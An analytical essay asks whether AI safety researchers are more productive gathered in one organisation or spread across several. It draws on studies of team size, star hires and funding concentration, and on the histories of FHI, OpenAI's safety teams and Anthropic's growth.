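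Under the same equation, two leaders with five people each would publish about 39 papers, ten more than one leader with ten people. Cook and his colleagues recommend paying for more leaders unless students and postdoctoral researchers cost less than a fifth as much as a leader, although they admit that the average leader would then be weaker. That is a bigger concern in AI safety, because the field is short of people who are ready to lead. None of this favours one employer over several, because ten group leaders could work at one company or be spread across ten non-profits.

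*Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities* (Zhang, Wapman and colleagues, 2022) shows that the effect of having more staff can easily be mistaken for the effect of having brilliant colleagues. The study covered 78,802 American academics at 262 universities. Those at the most prestigious universities published about twice as much as those at the least prestigious. *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment* (Way, Morgan and colleagues, 2019) had attributed such differences to the workplace, and Zhang and colleagues wanted to know what about the workplace helped.

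One study separated the papers academics wrote with junior members of their own groups from their other papers. In subjects where professors usually run a group and publish with it, the top tenth of universities had on average 4.2 times as many funded students and postdoctoral researchers per professor as the bottom tenth. These junior researchers published hardly any more at prestigious universities than elsewhere. Professors at prestigious universities published more papers, largely because more people worked for them.

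For each step up a ten-step scale of prestige, professors published 0.06 more papers a year with their groups and 0.04 more without them, so junior labour doesn't explain the whole difference. The evidence closest to an experiment comes from 778 professors who changed university. Three to four years later, those who moved to places with more funded juniors had about 0.9 more people in their groups than similar professors who moved to places with fewer. This shows that a new workplace can change the size of a group, but not that it makes anyone in the group more productive. A senior researcher who joins a frontier AI company and gains four engineers will probably publish more, but a non-profit with the money to hire four engineers could offer the same advantage.

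### Should a few researchers get most of the money?

Studies of funding ask a related question, because a researcher with a bigger grant can hire more people. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, compared the grants of 374 Canadian scientists with their later papers and citations. They described the relationship as

impact = *a* × funding^*b*

where *a* is a constant. If *b* is above 1, doubling a grant more than doubles the results, and large grants are the better buy. If *b* is below 1, the same money achieves more when more people share it. Most of the estimates were below 1, and none was clearly above it. Funding explained at most 28 per cent of the differences between researchers.

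They also found that a scientist with twice the average grant could expect their best paper to receive 58 per cent more citations than an average scientist's best paper. But the same money could support two average scientists. Because success varies so much between people, the better-funded scientist's best paper received, on average, 14 per cent fewer citations than the best paper from the pair.

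Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, ran a similar test on 12,720 researchers in Quebec. In their full data, *b* was below 1 in every field and on every measure, but its size depended heavily on a few outliers. For papers in natural science and engineering, *b* was 0.32, so researchers with twice the funding tended to publish 25 per cent more papers. After 60 outliers were removed from the 3,142 researchers in that field, *b* was 0.92, and twice the funding went with 90 per cent more papers. Without outliers, *b* for highly cited papers in the same field rose to 1.22, the only sign of increasing returns in the study.

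Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2020), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, screened 3,567 articles on this question and examined 92 closely. In an article for Research Professional News, they wrote that the results were not clear-cut and that many of the studies had conceptual weaknesses. There is also a serious case for concentrating funding, because some science needs telescopes, particle accelerators or supercomputers that no small grant could buy, as *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* points out. The same can be true of experiments on large AI models, where a grant that pays for half of the computing power needed may produce nothing.

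Researchers can share expensive equipment without working for the same organisation, however, as many universities already do with telescopes. The funding studies look at how much money each researcher gets rather than how many researchers work for one employer. A company with 200 safety researchers can give each the same budget as a non-profit with 20. The Canadian results are evidence against gathering researchers only if it leaves a few leaders controlling most of the staff and computers.

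### Small teams in a large organisation

If 100 safety researchers work in teams of four, there are 25 teams whether they all work for one company or are split evenly among five organisations, and the number of authors on their papers would be the same. Evidence that small teams have newer ideas therefore wouldn't show how many employers the field needs. Evidence for large teams wouldn't either, since people from five organisations can write a paper together. In the earlier example, the work of coordinating made one organisation of 100 less productive. That effect would be smaller if each researcher mostly had to coordinate with three others.

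An employer can change how much freedom a small team has. Wu, Wang and Evans found that small teams funded by major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones. They suggested that reviewers might prefer cautious proposals, or that teams might feel bound to carry out the plans they had promised. The finding relies on the disputed index and on papers from only five years, but their explanation is plausible. If it is right, a four-person team in a large company will behave like a small team only if its managers let it change direction. An independent non-profit could be constrained by its main funder in the same way.

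There is little direct evidence on how an organisation's size affects its researchers' work. *The Higher-Ed Organizational-Scholar Tension*, a paper on what helps academics perform well, reports that researchers in larger departments tend to publish more, perhaps because they have more people to work with and learn from. But larger departments may also attract stronger applicants or have more funded students. The Nazi dismissals avoided this sorting problem, but Waldinger's estimates are consistent with anything from no benefit to a sizeable one from each additional colleague. A fair test for AI safety would compare teams of the same size, with similar leaders and computing power, at employers of very different sizes. Nobody seems to have done this for any science.

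## Do strong institutions stay strong because good people attract good people?

A strong researcher can improve an organisation by attracting other strong researchers, even if colleagues have no effect on each other's output. If those recruits attract others in turn, a small early lead could grow for decades.

### What happens after a department hires a star

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (*How stars matter*, 2017) tested this on evolutionary biologists at 140 American and Canadian universities between 1980 and 2008. They counted everyone at a university who published in the subject as one department, including those formally in chemistry or statistics. A star was anyone whose earlier papers, weighted by citations, put them in the top 10 per cent. During the period, 106 of the departments recruited a star. They compared each department's output before and after its first star arrived, using the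 other departments to allow for general trends.

After a star scientist joined a department, output per scientist rose by 46 per cent, excluding the star's own work. The increase came from new recruits, as the scientists already there published about as much as before. The new recruits had records 64 per cent stronger than those of earlier recruits, and the improvement began the year after the star arrived.

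The estimate for existing staff is imprecise, with a margin of error from a fall of about 24 per cent to a rise of about 17 per cent. It also combines two groups with different results. Staff who had cited the star's work before the move, about 9 per cent of the total, nearly doubled their output. Everyone else's output fell by an estimated 16 per cent, which is too uncertain to distinguish from no change. Much of the gain in the star's own field went to people who wrote papers with the star, which fits the evidence that co-authors matter more than neighbours.

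Agrawal and his colleagues explain the losers with a model of recruitment. Suppose a department has a fixed number of posts to fill and hires the best applicants first. In the star's field, the quality of the last person it hires is

*a*(1 + *s*)*A*₁ + *bA*₂ − *cH*₁

where *A*₁ is the department's existing body of work in that field, *A*₂ is its work in other fields, and *H*₁ is the number of posts it gives to the star's field. The star's record, as a fraction of *A*₁, is *s*. The constants *a* and *b* measure how strongly good work of each kind attracts applicants, and *c* measures how fast quality falls as the department goes down its list. Hiring the star raises the quality of every applicant in the field by *a* × *s* × *A*₁. Applicants in other fields improve too, but by less, so a department that wants the best recruits moves posts into the star's field. A biologist in another field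 may then get better new colleagues but fewer who share their interests.

The model also predicts that a star matters most where *s* is large, which usually means at a weaker department. Consistent with this, output per scientist outside the top 25 departments rose by about three-quarters after a star arrived. Inside the top 25 it did not rise, and the estimates imply that existing staff published about 46 per cent less. Some of that fall may be an artefact, because Agrawal and colleagues ranked departments by their output in the year before the star came, and a department that had just had an unusually good year would tend to publish less afterwards anyway.

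Xu described Anthropic as having a better reputation among safety researchers than Google DeepMind. If AI companies behaved like biology departments, hiring another famous researcher would help recruitment more at Google DeepMind than at Anthropic. That assumption is quite uncertain, because the average department in the study had only 26 scientists, and none of them had to keep secrets from other employers.

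Stars don't move at random, either. A university with a rich new donor might hire a star and several other good people, and the star would wrongly get credit for the improvement. The economists found little sign of this. Output had not been rising before the star came, and developmental biologists at the same universities, who would also have benefited from a general increase in funds, did no better afterwards. But when the economists allowed each department to follow its own long-term trend, the 46 per cent gain shrank to 22 per cent. They call their estimates suggestive. Some stars may also have negotiated jobs for particular colleagues before agreeing to come, and those hires would not be evidence that good people attract good people.

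Most of the new recruits were established scientists. Half had already published for nearly ten years at another university, so the departments that hired them gained largely at the expense of others. Agrawal and his colleagues say their results fit a redistribution between departments better than an overall gain.

AI safety could be different because it still draws people from other subjects. If a famous safety researcher persuades an engineer to leave advertising and test models for dangerous behaviour, the field gains a person. Attracting someone from another company's safety team helps the field only if that person does better work after the move. An organisation that claims to draw talent into the field should therefore be able to say where its recruits would otherwise have worked.

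### Losing people and losing buildings

If good people attract good people, departments that lose their best people should struggle to replace them. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares two losses German science suffered, the people dismissed by the Nazis and the buildings destroyed by Allied bombing in the Second World War.

Bombing makes a good natural experiment because the bombers were so inaccurate that whether they hit a particular physics institute had little to do with the quality of its physics. A Progress Forum summary of *Bombs, Brains, and Science* reports that only about a fifth of British bombers got within five miles of their destination. One raid on Karlsruhe and Stuttgart in 1941 also hit 25 other cities.

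| | Dismissal of scientists | Bombing of buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Short-run fall in a department's output after a 10% loss | 0.2 standard deviations | 0.05 standard deviations |
| Long-run effect | Loss persisted until at least 1980 | Loss disappeared, and by 1970 bombed departments were doing better |
| Estimated loss of papers in top journals | 9,576 (33.5%), 1933–1980 | 1,028 (5.7%), 1944–1980 |

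The bombed departments may have ended up ahead because they replaced old laboratories with modern ones. Nothing similar happened after the dismissals. Losing a scientist in the top 5 per cent cut a department's output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations in the long run, compared with 0.2 for an average scientist.

This can be true even though Waldinger earlier found that the scientists who stayed kept publishing at their usual rate. Suppose two stars in a department of ten publish four papers a year each and the other eight publish one each, for a total of 16. The government dismisses the stars. The other eight publish as much as before, so a study of individuals finds no effect. The university then fills the two posts, but without the stars it can attract only people who publish one paper a year. Although nobody's productivity has changed, the department now publishes ten papers a year instead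 of 16, and this will continue for as long as it recruits similar people.

Waldinger's totals suggest that most of the damage came from problems replacing the dismissed scientists. Those scientists published 1,181 papers in top journals between 1933 and 1980, about an eighth of the number he estimates their departments lost. The *Bombs, Brains, and Science* summary attributes the lasting decline to the universities' failure to recruit at their former level.

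The same totals probably exaggerate the loss to German science as a whole, because they come from comparing departments that lost people with departments that did not. If a promising chemist in 1950 chose a university that had escaped the dismissals over one that had not, the first university's output would rise and the second's would fall. The difference would look like damage even though Germany still had the chemist. In the example, the missing six papers a year might appear at another German university. Some research also moved abroad. Einstein, John von Neumann and Eugene Wigner all went to Princeton, which became a centre of mathematics and physics as Göttingen declined.

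A reader of the summary objected that the dismissals, unlike the bombing, were a deliberate policy. Good scientists may have avoided the universities that had dismissed scientists because they feared persecution, not because those colleagues had gone. But every German university was under the same government, so a general fear would have affected them all and would not explain the differences between them. Fear could still have distorted the comparison if the purges had been harsher where local Nazis were stronger, but the dismissals had little to do with how many committed Nazis a department contained.

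Agrawal and colleagues found that after a star left an evolutionary biology department, the quality of later recruits fell by about 45 per cent, which agrees with Waldinger's results. The output of the people who remained also fell, by about 21 per cent, which does not. Stars may leave departments that are already in decline, a problem that studies of sudden dismissals avoid.

The comparison between people and buildings also comes from a time when equipment was cheap. After an air raid severely damaged Cologne's Chemical Institute and its Institute of Applied Physics, the damage claims were about $300,000 and $800,000 in 2011 money. A single instrument in a modern laboratory can be worth more than that. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021) describes a study of explosions, fires and floods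 at research institutions, which found that the output of scientists who lost specialised equipment fell sharply and for a long time. Safety experiments on frontier models need a great deal of computing power, so Waldinger's ratio between people and buildings is little help in dividing a safety budget between salaries and computers.

### When does a lead grow?

A department can stay strong for fifty years without getting any stronger. Suppose it replaces a tenth of its staff each year, and suppose that when its staff are better than a rival's by some amount, its new recruits are better by *k* times that amount. The fraction of its original lead that remains after *t* years is

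(1 − 0.1(1 − *k*))^*t*

If *k* is 0, meaning good staff don't attract good recruits at all, less than 1 per cent of the lead remains after 47 years, the time between the dismissals and the end of Waldinger's data. If *k* is 0.8, about 39 per cent remains. At exactly 1 the lead lasts for ever, and at 1.2 it grows to two and a half times its original size in that time. The lead compounds only if *k* is above 1, but a lower value can still preserve an advantage long after the people who created it have retired. That is probably what most people notice when they say that strong institutions stay strong.

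The lasting loss Waldinger found suggests that *k* was fairly high in German science, perhaps close to 1, though a university's prestige, money and location can also keep attracting recruits, whoever works there. There is less sign that *k* was above 1. If it usually were, the leading departments in a subject would produce a growing share of its output. *Collaboration, Stars, and the Changing Organization of Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2013) found that in evolutionary biology, the top fifth of departments produced about 75 per cent of citation-weighted papers in 1980 but only about 60 per cent in 2000, while the top fifth of individual scientists increased their share. This is hard to reconcile with a process in which the best departments inevitably pull further ahead, though it covers only one subject over twenty years, and new departments may have grown for reasons unrelated to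 recruitment.

### The Laboratory of Molecular Biology

Advocates of gathering talent can point to single laboratories that produced an unusual number of discoveries. The Medical Research Council's Laboratory of Molecular Biology (LMB) in Cambridge is among the best examples. It began in 1947 as a small unit that the council set up so that Max Perutz and John Kendrew could use X-rays to study the structure of proteins. Francis Crick and James Watson worked out the structure of DNA there. Later members found a way to read the sequence of DNA, learned to make unlimited quantities of identical antibodies, and helped to solve the structure of the ribosome, which builds proteins in cells.

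The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Fast Facts* lists 12 Nobel Prizes shared by 16 of the lab's scientists. The building that opened in 2013 has room for about 440 scientists and 160 support staff, in four divisions. Each main laboratory area holds 40 people at benches, with their group leaders' offices and shared equipment close by. The Medical Research Council planned to give the lab almost £170 million in core funding between 2012 and 2017, or roughly £77,000 a year for each scientist, before any outside grants.

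The laboratory's recent work is also strong. *Nature* published a study of the LMB in 2024. *The strategy behind one of the most successful labs in the world* (2024), a reprint of the study's opening, reports that 36 per cent of the laboratory's output from 2015 to 2019 was among the 10 per cent of papers most cited worldwide. The study acknowledges the LMB's exceptional people and generous, stable funding, but argues that the way it is organised made discoveries more likely. According to Research Professional News, the study concluded that a clear management strategy is critical for major breakthroughs.

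Good people attracting good people would also explain this record, but so would money. The LMB's discoveries have paid for more research. By the laboratory's account, patents had brought in over £700 million from royalties and the sale of shares, enough to cover five years' running costs and the new building. A laboratory can therefore stay strong because its early successes made it rich, even if applicants don't care who works there.

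Size is an even less likely explanation for the early successes, because the LMB became large after it had become famous. Three of the 12 prizes came by the end of 1962, the year the LMB opened its first building, and were for work its scientists had done before moving in.

The laboratory also lists 12 other Nobel laureates who spent time there as students, visitors or staff. Elizabeth Blackburn did her doctorate there in the early 1970s and Roger Kornberg was a postdoctoral visitor. The list suggests that science as a whole has gained from people who passed through the LMB. But ambitious young biologists had good reason to go there, so many of them might have done equally well after training elsewhere.

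### What other successful laboratories had in common

*Research organizations and major discoveries in twentieth-century science* (Hollingsworth, 2002) draws on case studies from about 200 organisations in Britain, France, Germany and the United States. Hollingsworth defined a major discovery in biomedicine as one that gave scientists in several fields a new way of thinking about an important problem. He identified these discoveries mainly by prizes, but also included near misses, such as work that received ten nominations for a Nobel Prize in any three years before 1940. If a scientist did the work at more than one organisation, each organisation got credit.

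Only six organisations had large numbers of these discoveries: the University of Cambridge, the Institut Pasteur, the California Institute of Technology, the medical school at Johns Hopkins, Harvard's College of Arts and Sciences, and Rockefeller University in New York. Rockefeller had the most, although it was relatively small.

Hollingsworth concluded that the successful organisations could hire and change direction without outside approval. They brought together people from several fields, but few enough that they could understand each other, and the scientists ate together, wrote papers together and criticised each other's work. Very large organisations rarely made major discoveries. They tended to divide into departments that each hired narrow specialists, and to control budgets and research programmes centrally.

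His account of how Rockefeller began fits poorly with the idea that an institution needs famous people to attract good ones. When it opened as a research institute in 1901, most senior American professors thought it too risky to join. Its first director, Simon Flexner, had to assemble what one early member called a "motley group" of outsiders. Many were immigrants, including Karl Landsteiner from Austria and Hideyo Noguchi from Japan, and several were Jewish at a time of strong antisemitism. Flexner built a great institution partly by hiring people whom established universities undervalued. Hiring of this kind is also the most likely to benefit a whole field, because the rest of the field loses much less when a recruit would otherwise have had a poor post, or none, than when a professor is hired away from Harvard.

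### Bell Labs

For most of the twentieth century, AT&T ran the American telephone system as a regulated monopoly and used part of the income to fund Bell Telephone Laboratories. Three of the lab's physicists made the first transistor in 1947, and a year later Claude Shannon published his mathematical theory of information there. Admirers of the lab credit its mixture of physicists, chemists and engineers, who worked in the same buildings on a telephone network that kept producing difficult problems. The monopoly's steady income let them spend years on a question. Making the transistor required people who understood how electrons behave in solids and people who could prepare very pure materials.

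In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all its existing patents royalty-free. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler, Nagler and colleagues, 2020) found that other companies then produced more inventions that built on those patents. Much of the increase came from small and young companies. There was no such increase in telephone equipment, where AT&T still controlled the market and a newcomer would have had trouble selling anything.

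The decree gave people outside Bell Labs the right to use its inventions, while its scientists continued to work together there. The result is therefore evidence against keeping discoveries inside a company, but it doesn't show whether the scientists should have worked for the same one. For AI safety, the nearest equivalent would be a company that gathered strong researchers and published nearly everything they learned.

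The break-up of AT&T in 1984 separated the local telephone companies from the rest of the business and moved some of Bell Labs' staff to a new research organisation that served those companies. In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (2022), Watzinger and Schnitzer found that American patenting in telecommunications increased and became more varied, mainly because of companies with no connection to the old monopoly. But the break-up also opened the market to competitors, which gave them a new reason to invent, so we can't tell from it what dispersing researchers would have done if the market had stayed the same. Patent counts also treat a minor improvement to a switch and the transistor as about the same, while the case for Bell Labs rests on a few discoveries as important as the transistor.

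### What a fair comparison would need

People who want to build a great laboratory study great laboratories, but this can make a common feature look like a cause. Suppose that 80 of 100 laboratories gather famous scientists, and that one in ten makes a major discovery whether or not it gathers them. Eight of the ten successful laboratories will then have gathered famous scientists. A visitor who sees only those ten will conclude that gathering them is important, even though it made no difference. To find this out, the visitor would also have to look at the 90 unsuccessful laboratories, 72 of which gathered famous scientists too.

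Hollingsworth partly avoided this mistake by including a control group of respected organisations that had made few major discoveries, but this group leaves out mediocre laboratories and any that closed. His team also already knew each organisation's record of discovery when they judged qualities such as leadership and communication, which could have biased them. For example, they might have seen a director who gave scientists complete freedom as visionary if the scientists succeeded but negligent if they failed.

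A better study would start with every laboratory founded in a subject in a given period, including those that no longer exist. It would record how each one hired, how much money it had and how it organised its groups before anyone knew the results. It would compare discoveries per scientist and per pound, since a laboratory with 700 staff has more chances of a Nobel Prize than one with 50. It would also follow the places that lost scientists to the successful laboratories.

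Near misses might provide a quicker test. According to a reader's comment on the *Bombs, Brains, and Science* summary, Helmers and Overman (2016) studied the effects of the Diamond Light Source, a large British research facility, by comparing its site with the one that narrowly missed getting it. The same method would work for people. When a star has offers from two departments of similar quality, the one the star turns down shows roughly what would have happened to the other without the star. Employers rarely publish the offers that people turn down, but a funder that supports several AI safety organisations could ask each of them for a confidential list.

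## What happened when AI safety researchers gathered in one organisation?

AI safety is too young to have had an equivalent of Bell Labs, but an unusual share of its researchers have worked together in several groups. One of the first was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at the University of Oxford in 2005. Sandberg, one of its longest-serving members, recounts its history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) and warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete.

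FHI began with Bostrom and three salaried researchers. Between November 2005 and July 2007 it produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books. Much of this work was about the ethics of human enhancement, and Sandberg thinks researchers may have done a fair amount of it only to satisfy grants. AI became a main subject after 2009, when Bostrom started a book on threats to human survival and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. A study group at the institute discussed his drafts and wrote related papers. FHI hired its first two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. The chapter became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014 that brought the risks of AI to a wide audience.

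Arguments between colleagues over a draft are a good example of the feedback that the commenter in Xu's thread had in mind, but FHI did this work while it was small. Most of its money came after the book's success, and it peaked at around 40 staff just before the pandemic. Sandberg remembers research meetings with standing room only, and days when he never reached his office because he got into conversations on the way. Those 40 people worked on AI, biological threats, population ethics and much else, so few of them could have collaborated closely on any one subject. Sandberg also thinks that FHI's informal early habits could not survive its growth, and that it partly failed to replace them with something better.

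FHI's trouble with the university was more serious. In 2018 the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million, at the time the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. FHI never spent a large part of it, because the faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring and then stopped the hiring. An FHI administrator worked out that it took 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. From 2020 the faculty barred FHI from raising money or recruiting. Researchers left, the faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg accepts that FHI was partly to blame, because it put little effort into university politics and several times misjudged how other departments would take its messages, though the faculty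 might well blame it for more.

FHI's largest team had already left. The political scientist Allan Dafoe had joined FHI in 2017 to set up this team as a programme on AI governance, which studies how governments and companies should manage the technology. In 2021 the programme left Oxford to get away from the faculty's restrictions and became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). GovAI had 40 staff in a September 2025 tally of AI safety organisations, as many as the whole of FHI had at its peak. FHI's administrator Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had earlier become the founding executive director of a similar centre at Cambridge. Owain Evans, who did technical work at FHI, now leads a small research group called Truthful AI.

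FHI also sent people out into the field on purpose. It hired on two- or three-year contracts and, by Sandberg's estimate, offered extensions to only about 30 per cent of its hires. This let it take chances on unusual candidates. Its effect on its alumni is hard to judge, because it chose people with rare interests who might have started something anyway.

### OpenAI's first safety researchers

OpenAI's early safety staff scattered much more suddenly. An outsider who later traced the departures, mainly through LinkedIn profiles, found that none of the seven members of the main alignment team, then called Reflection, had gone to Anthropic, and four were still at OpenAI when the outsider checked. This complicates the common story that the company's safety team walked out at the end of 2020 to found Anthropic. Reflection had trained a language model to write better summaries by having people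 choose between pairs of them, an early use of the method that later made chatbots helpful.

The people who did leave for Anthropic came from around that team. Dario Amodei ran research at OpenAI and had built several of its safety teams, and Daniela Amodei oversaw safety and policy. Chris Olah led interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Jack Clark directed policy, and Tom Brown had led the engineering of GPT-3, then the company's most advanced language model. Paul Christiano, who led the alignment team, left separately to start the Alignment Research Center, where his former colleague Beth Barnes began METR as a project.

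One company's early safety staff thus founded three well-known employers in about three years, and the three are very different. In the 2025 tally, the Alignment Research Center has four people, who do theoretical work, while METR has 31, who measure what models can do. Anthropic trains frontier models. It would have been hard for a single organisation to suit all three founders, so some of the gain from these departures may have come from doing each kind of work in an organisation of a suitable size.

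OpenAI also kept doing safety research. It hired Jan Leike, who had worked on technical AI safety at FHI in 2016, to lead alignment. The departures therefore increased the number of research groups in the field without closing the original one. It is impossible to know whether the same people would have produced more by staying together, but the dispute behind the split makes it doubtful that they could have stayed.

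### Superalignment and the teams that followed

In July 2023 OpenAI put Leike and its co-founder Ilya Sutskever in charge of a new Superalignment team, which aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. The team's best-known experiments tested whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems that outperform them.

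OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, when Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. Leike said that he had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Leike moved to Anthropic and criticised OpenAI when he left for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. Sutskever founded a rival company, Safe Superintelligence.

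It isn't clear how much safety research OpenAI lost. Fortune (2024) wrote later that month that many dozens of OpenAI's staff still worked on AI safety. In August a former researcher told the magazine that OpenAI had lost nearly half of its staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of what people can do (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Both statements can be true, because people who stop today's chatbot from giving dangerous advice work on AI safety but may not work on AGI safety. A company can therefore keep its total safety staff steady while losing most of the people who work on one kind of problem.

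More people left OpenAI that year. John Schulman, a co-founder who had taken over alignment, went to Anthropic in August and moved to a start-up, Thinking Machines, six months later. Lilian Weng, another safety leader, left in November and joined the same start-up. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI, resigned in October, and OpenAI broke up his team.

OpenAI created another group, Mission Alignment, in September 2024. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the company dissolved it in early 2026, moved its seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Data Phoenix describes the group's main job as explaining the company's mission to staff and the public, with some responsibility for checking that internal operations were consistent with it. Despite its name, it was not a research team like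 Superalignment. Its closure shows how readily OpenAI reorganises, but is almost no evidence about researchers' productivity.

The most recent case is OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assesses whether new models could cause catastrophes, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. Aleksander Mądry set it up in 2023. Palazzolo (2024) reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that the company had given him a different research job. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI denied it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

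The Financial Times's account and OpenAI's may be closer than they sound, since in both OpenAI seems to organise much of the work by subject. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that senior members had moved to existing teams to handle particular dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats. OpenAI replied that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times also reported that Achiam, the safety leader Johannes Heidecke and the ethics chief Chloe Bakalar had all recently left the company.

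If Preparedness staff now sit in several teams, they still share an employer and access to the same unreleased models. They may have lost some of the daily contact that the engineers at the online retailer had when they sat together, and gained contact with specialists in their subject. Someone who joins a large company to work with a particular group has no guarantee that the company will keep it together.

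### Anthropic's growth

A group from OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, and within a few years it became one of the main employers in AI safety. Many people in the field supported it from the start, and career advisers encouraged engineers to apply. Its researchers developed a way to train a model to follow written principles and have done some of the best-known work on interpretability. Critics within the field argue that it has since turned from cautious research towards selling its models, including to the military.

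Anthropic has recruited from funders and universities as well as from rival companies. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* explains why Carlsmith left the foundation, where he had worked full-time since 2019, to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. Sam Bowman led the New York University Alignment Research Group, which closed in 2024, and now works at Anthropic. Each move may have been a good decision, but any gain to the field is smaller than the gain to Anthropic, and a university group that closes also stops training students.

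The most quoted figures on Anthropic's ability to attract staff come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm. Nolan reports that SignalFire found engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse. For Google DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. SignalFire also found that 80 per cent of employees hired in the previous two years had stayed at Anthropic, compared with 78 per cent at DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta.

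These numbers cover technical staff and employees in general, so they don't show where safety researchers went. A fast-growing company will also attract more people from its rivals than it loses to them, even if nobody prefers working there. Suppose one company hires 500 people in a year and another hires 50, and each takes one recruit in twenty from the other. Then 25 people move in one direction and two or three in the other, a ratio of about 10 to 1. Growth is a weaker explanation in OpenAI's case, because OpenAI had itself added nearly 1,000 employees in about a year by late 2024. Anthropic's lead over DeepMind in keeping staff is only two percentage points, and the size of that lead could depend partly on DeepMind's restrictions on people who leave. According to Nolan, DeepMind reportedly bars some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months while continuing to pay them.

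### How many safety researchers work at each company?

Xu suspected in 2024 that too many safety researchers were choosing Anthropic, but there is still no agreed count of how many had. The September 2025 tally found about 620 full-time-equivalent staff working on technical AI safety at 68 active organisations, and nearly 500 more in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. Its compiler looked for organisations that focus on AGI safety or contribute significantly to it, and estimated staff numbers from their websites.

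No employer dominates on that count. The UK's AI Security Institute has the largest technical staff, at 50, and Anthropic has 40, or between 6 and 7 per cent of the total. The average organisation has about nine people. But the numbers are rough. A member of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical safety staff, not the ten in the tally. Another reader, at a Cambridge centre with 25 people in the non-technical list, thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant. The tally also lists Apart Research twice, and it probably omits people who work on safety at a university or company without calling it that.

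A participant in an online forum gave a very different figure, writing that more than half of the "talent-weighted" safety people in effective altruism worked at Anthropic. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and many AI safety researchers have come from it. Another participant doubted the figure, especially if it was meant to include people in non-technical jobs. The first replied that it came from spreadsheets kept over several years and checked with several other people, and put the current share at about 55 per cent. Anthropic's share was even larger in a plain list of full-time safety staff, but the first participant thought that was an overcount.

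Weighting by talent cannot by itself explain the gap between this estimate and the tally. If Anthropic had 40 of 620 technical researchers, they would have to be, on average, about 18 times as talented as researchers elsewhere for the company to have 55 per cent of the talent. The two people must have counted different populations. The forum estimate leaves out everyone outside effective altruism, including many academics, and probably counts far more of Anthropic's staff as safety people. It is the better figure for where members of that movement have gone, but a poor one for the whole field.

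The weighting also complicates any test of whether gathering researchers makes them more productive. People judge a researcher's talent largely by the research they have seen. If Anthropic makes its staff more productive, they will seem more talented, and the estimate will look like evidence that Anthropic merely hired the best people.

A third method is to count papers. A project published in 2026 used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences had accepted since 2019, and identified 2,328 as AI safety papers. Their share rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026, with one of the three conferences still to come that year.

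| Company | Technical safety staff in the 2025 tally | Safety papers with at least one author from the company, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | 51 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 107 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 74 |

Dividing one column by the other would be a mistake, because the papers go back to before Anthropic existed and a university team's paper appears in the table if it has even one DeepMind author. Researchers also publish much safety work in reports or on company websites instead of at conferences. When the project instead credited each paper to the organisation that seemed to have led it, DeepMind's total fell to 42, behind the MATS fellowship programme with 48. This suggests that company researchers often publish with outside partners, so counting each employer's staff misses many working relationships.

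The project's most surprising result is that the share of safety papers linked to the safety organisations, programmes or funders it tracked has fallen. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link, compared with 150 of the 954 it could check in 2026. The project misses some links and can't measure how much any paper reduces danger. Still, if the best-known safety organisations account for a falling share of published work, a plan to gather their staff would affect a smaller part of the field than in 2019.

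### Do strong groups produce founders?

The histories of FHI and OpenAI's early staff support a more modest case for gathering researchers, that people may learn fastest in a strong group and then do more good by leaving to start others. GovAI's staff had four years at FHI to develop a research agenda before they needed their own payroll, and Christiano had led an alignment team before he founded an organisation.

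The evidence would be stronger if founders came from such groups more often than from elsewhere. Nobody has compared how many former members of FHI or OpenAI's safety teams started an organisation with how many equally able people from smaller places did. Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research without spending years at a frontier company, and there are many others like him. The failures are also easy to overlook, as they are with the great laboratories.

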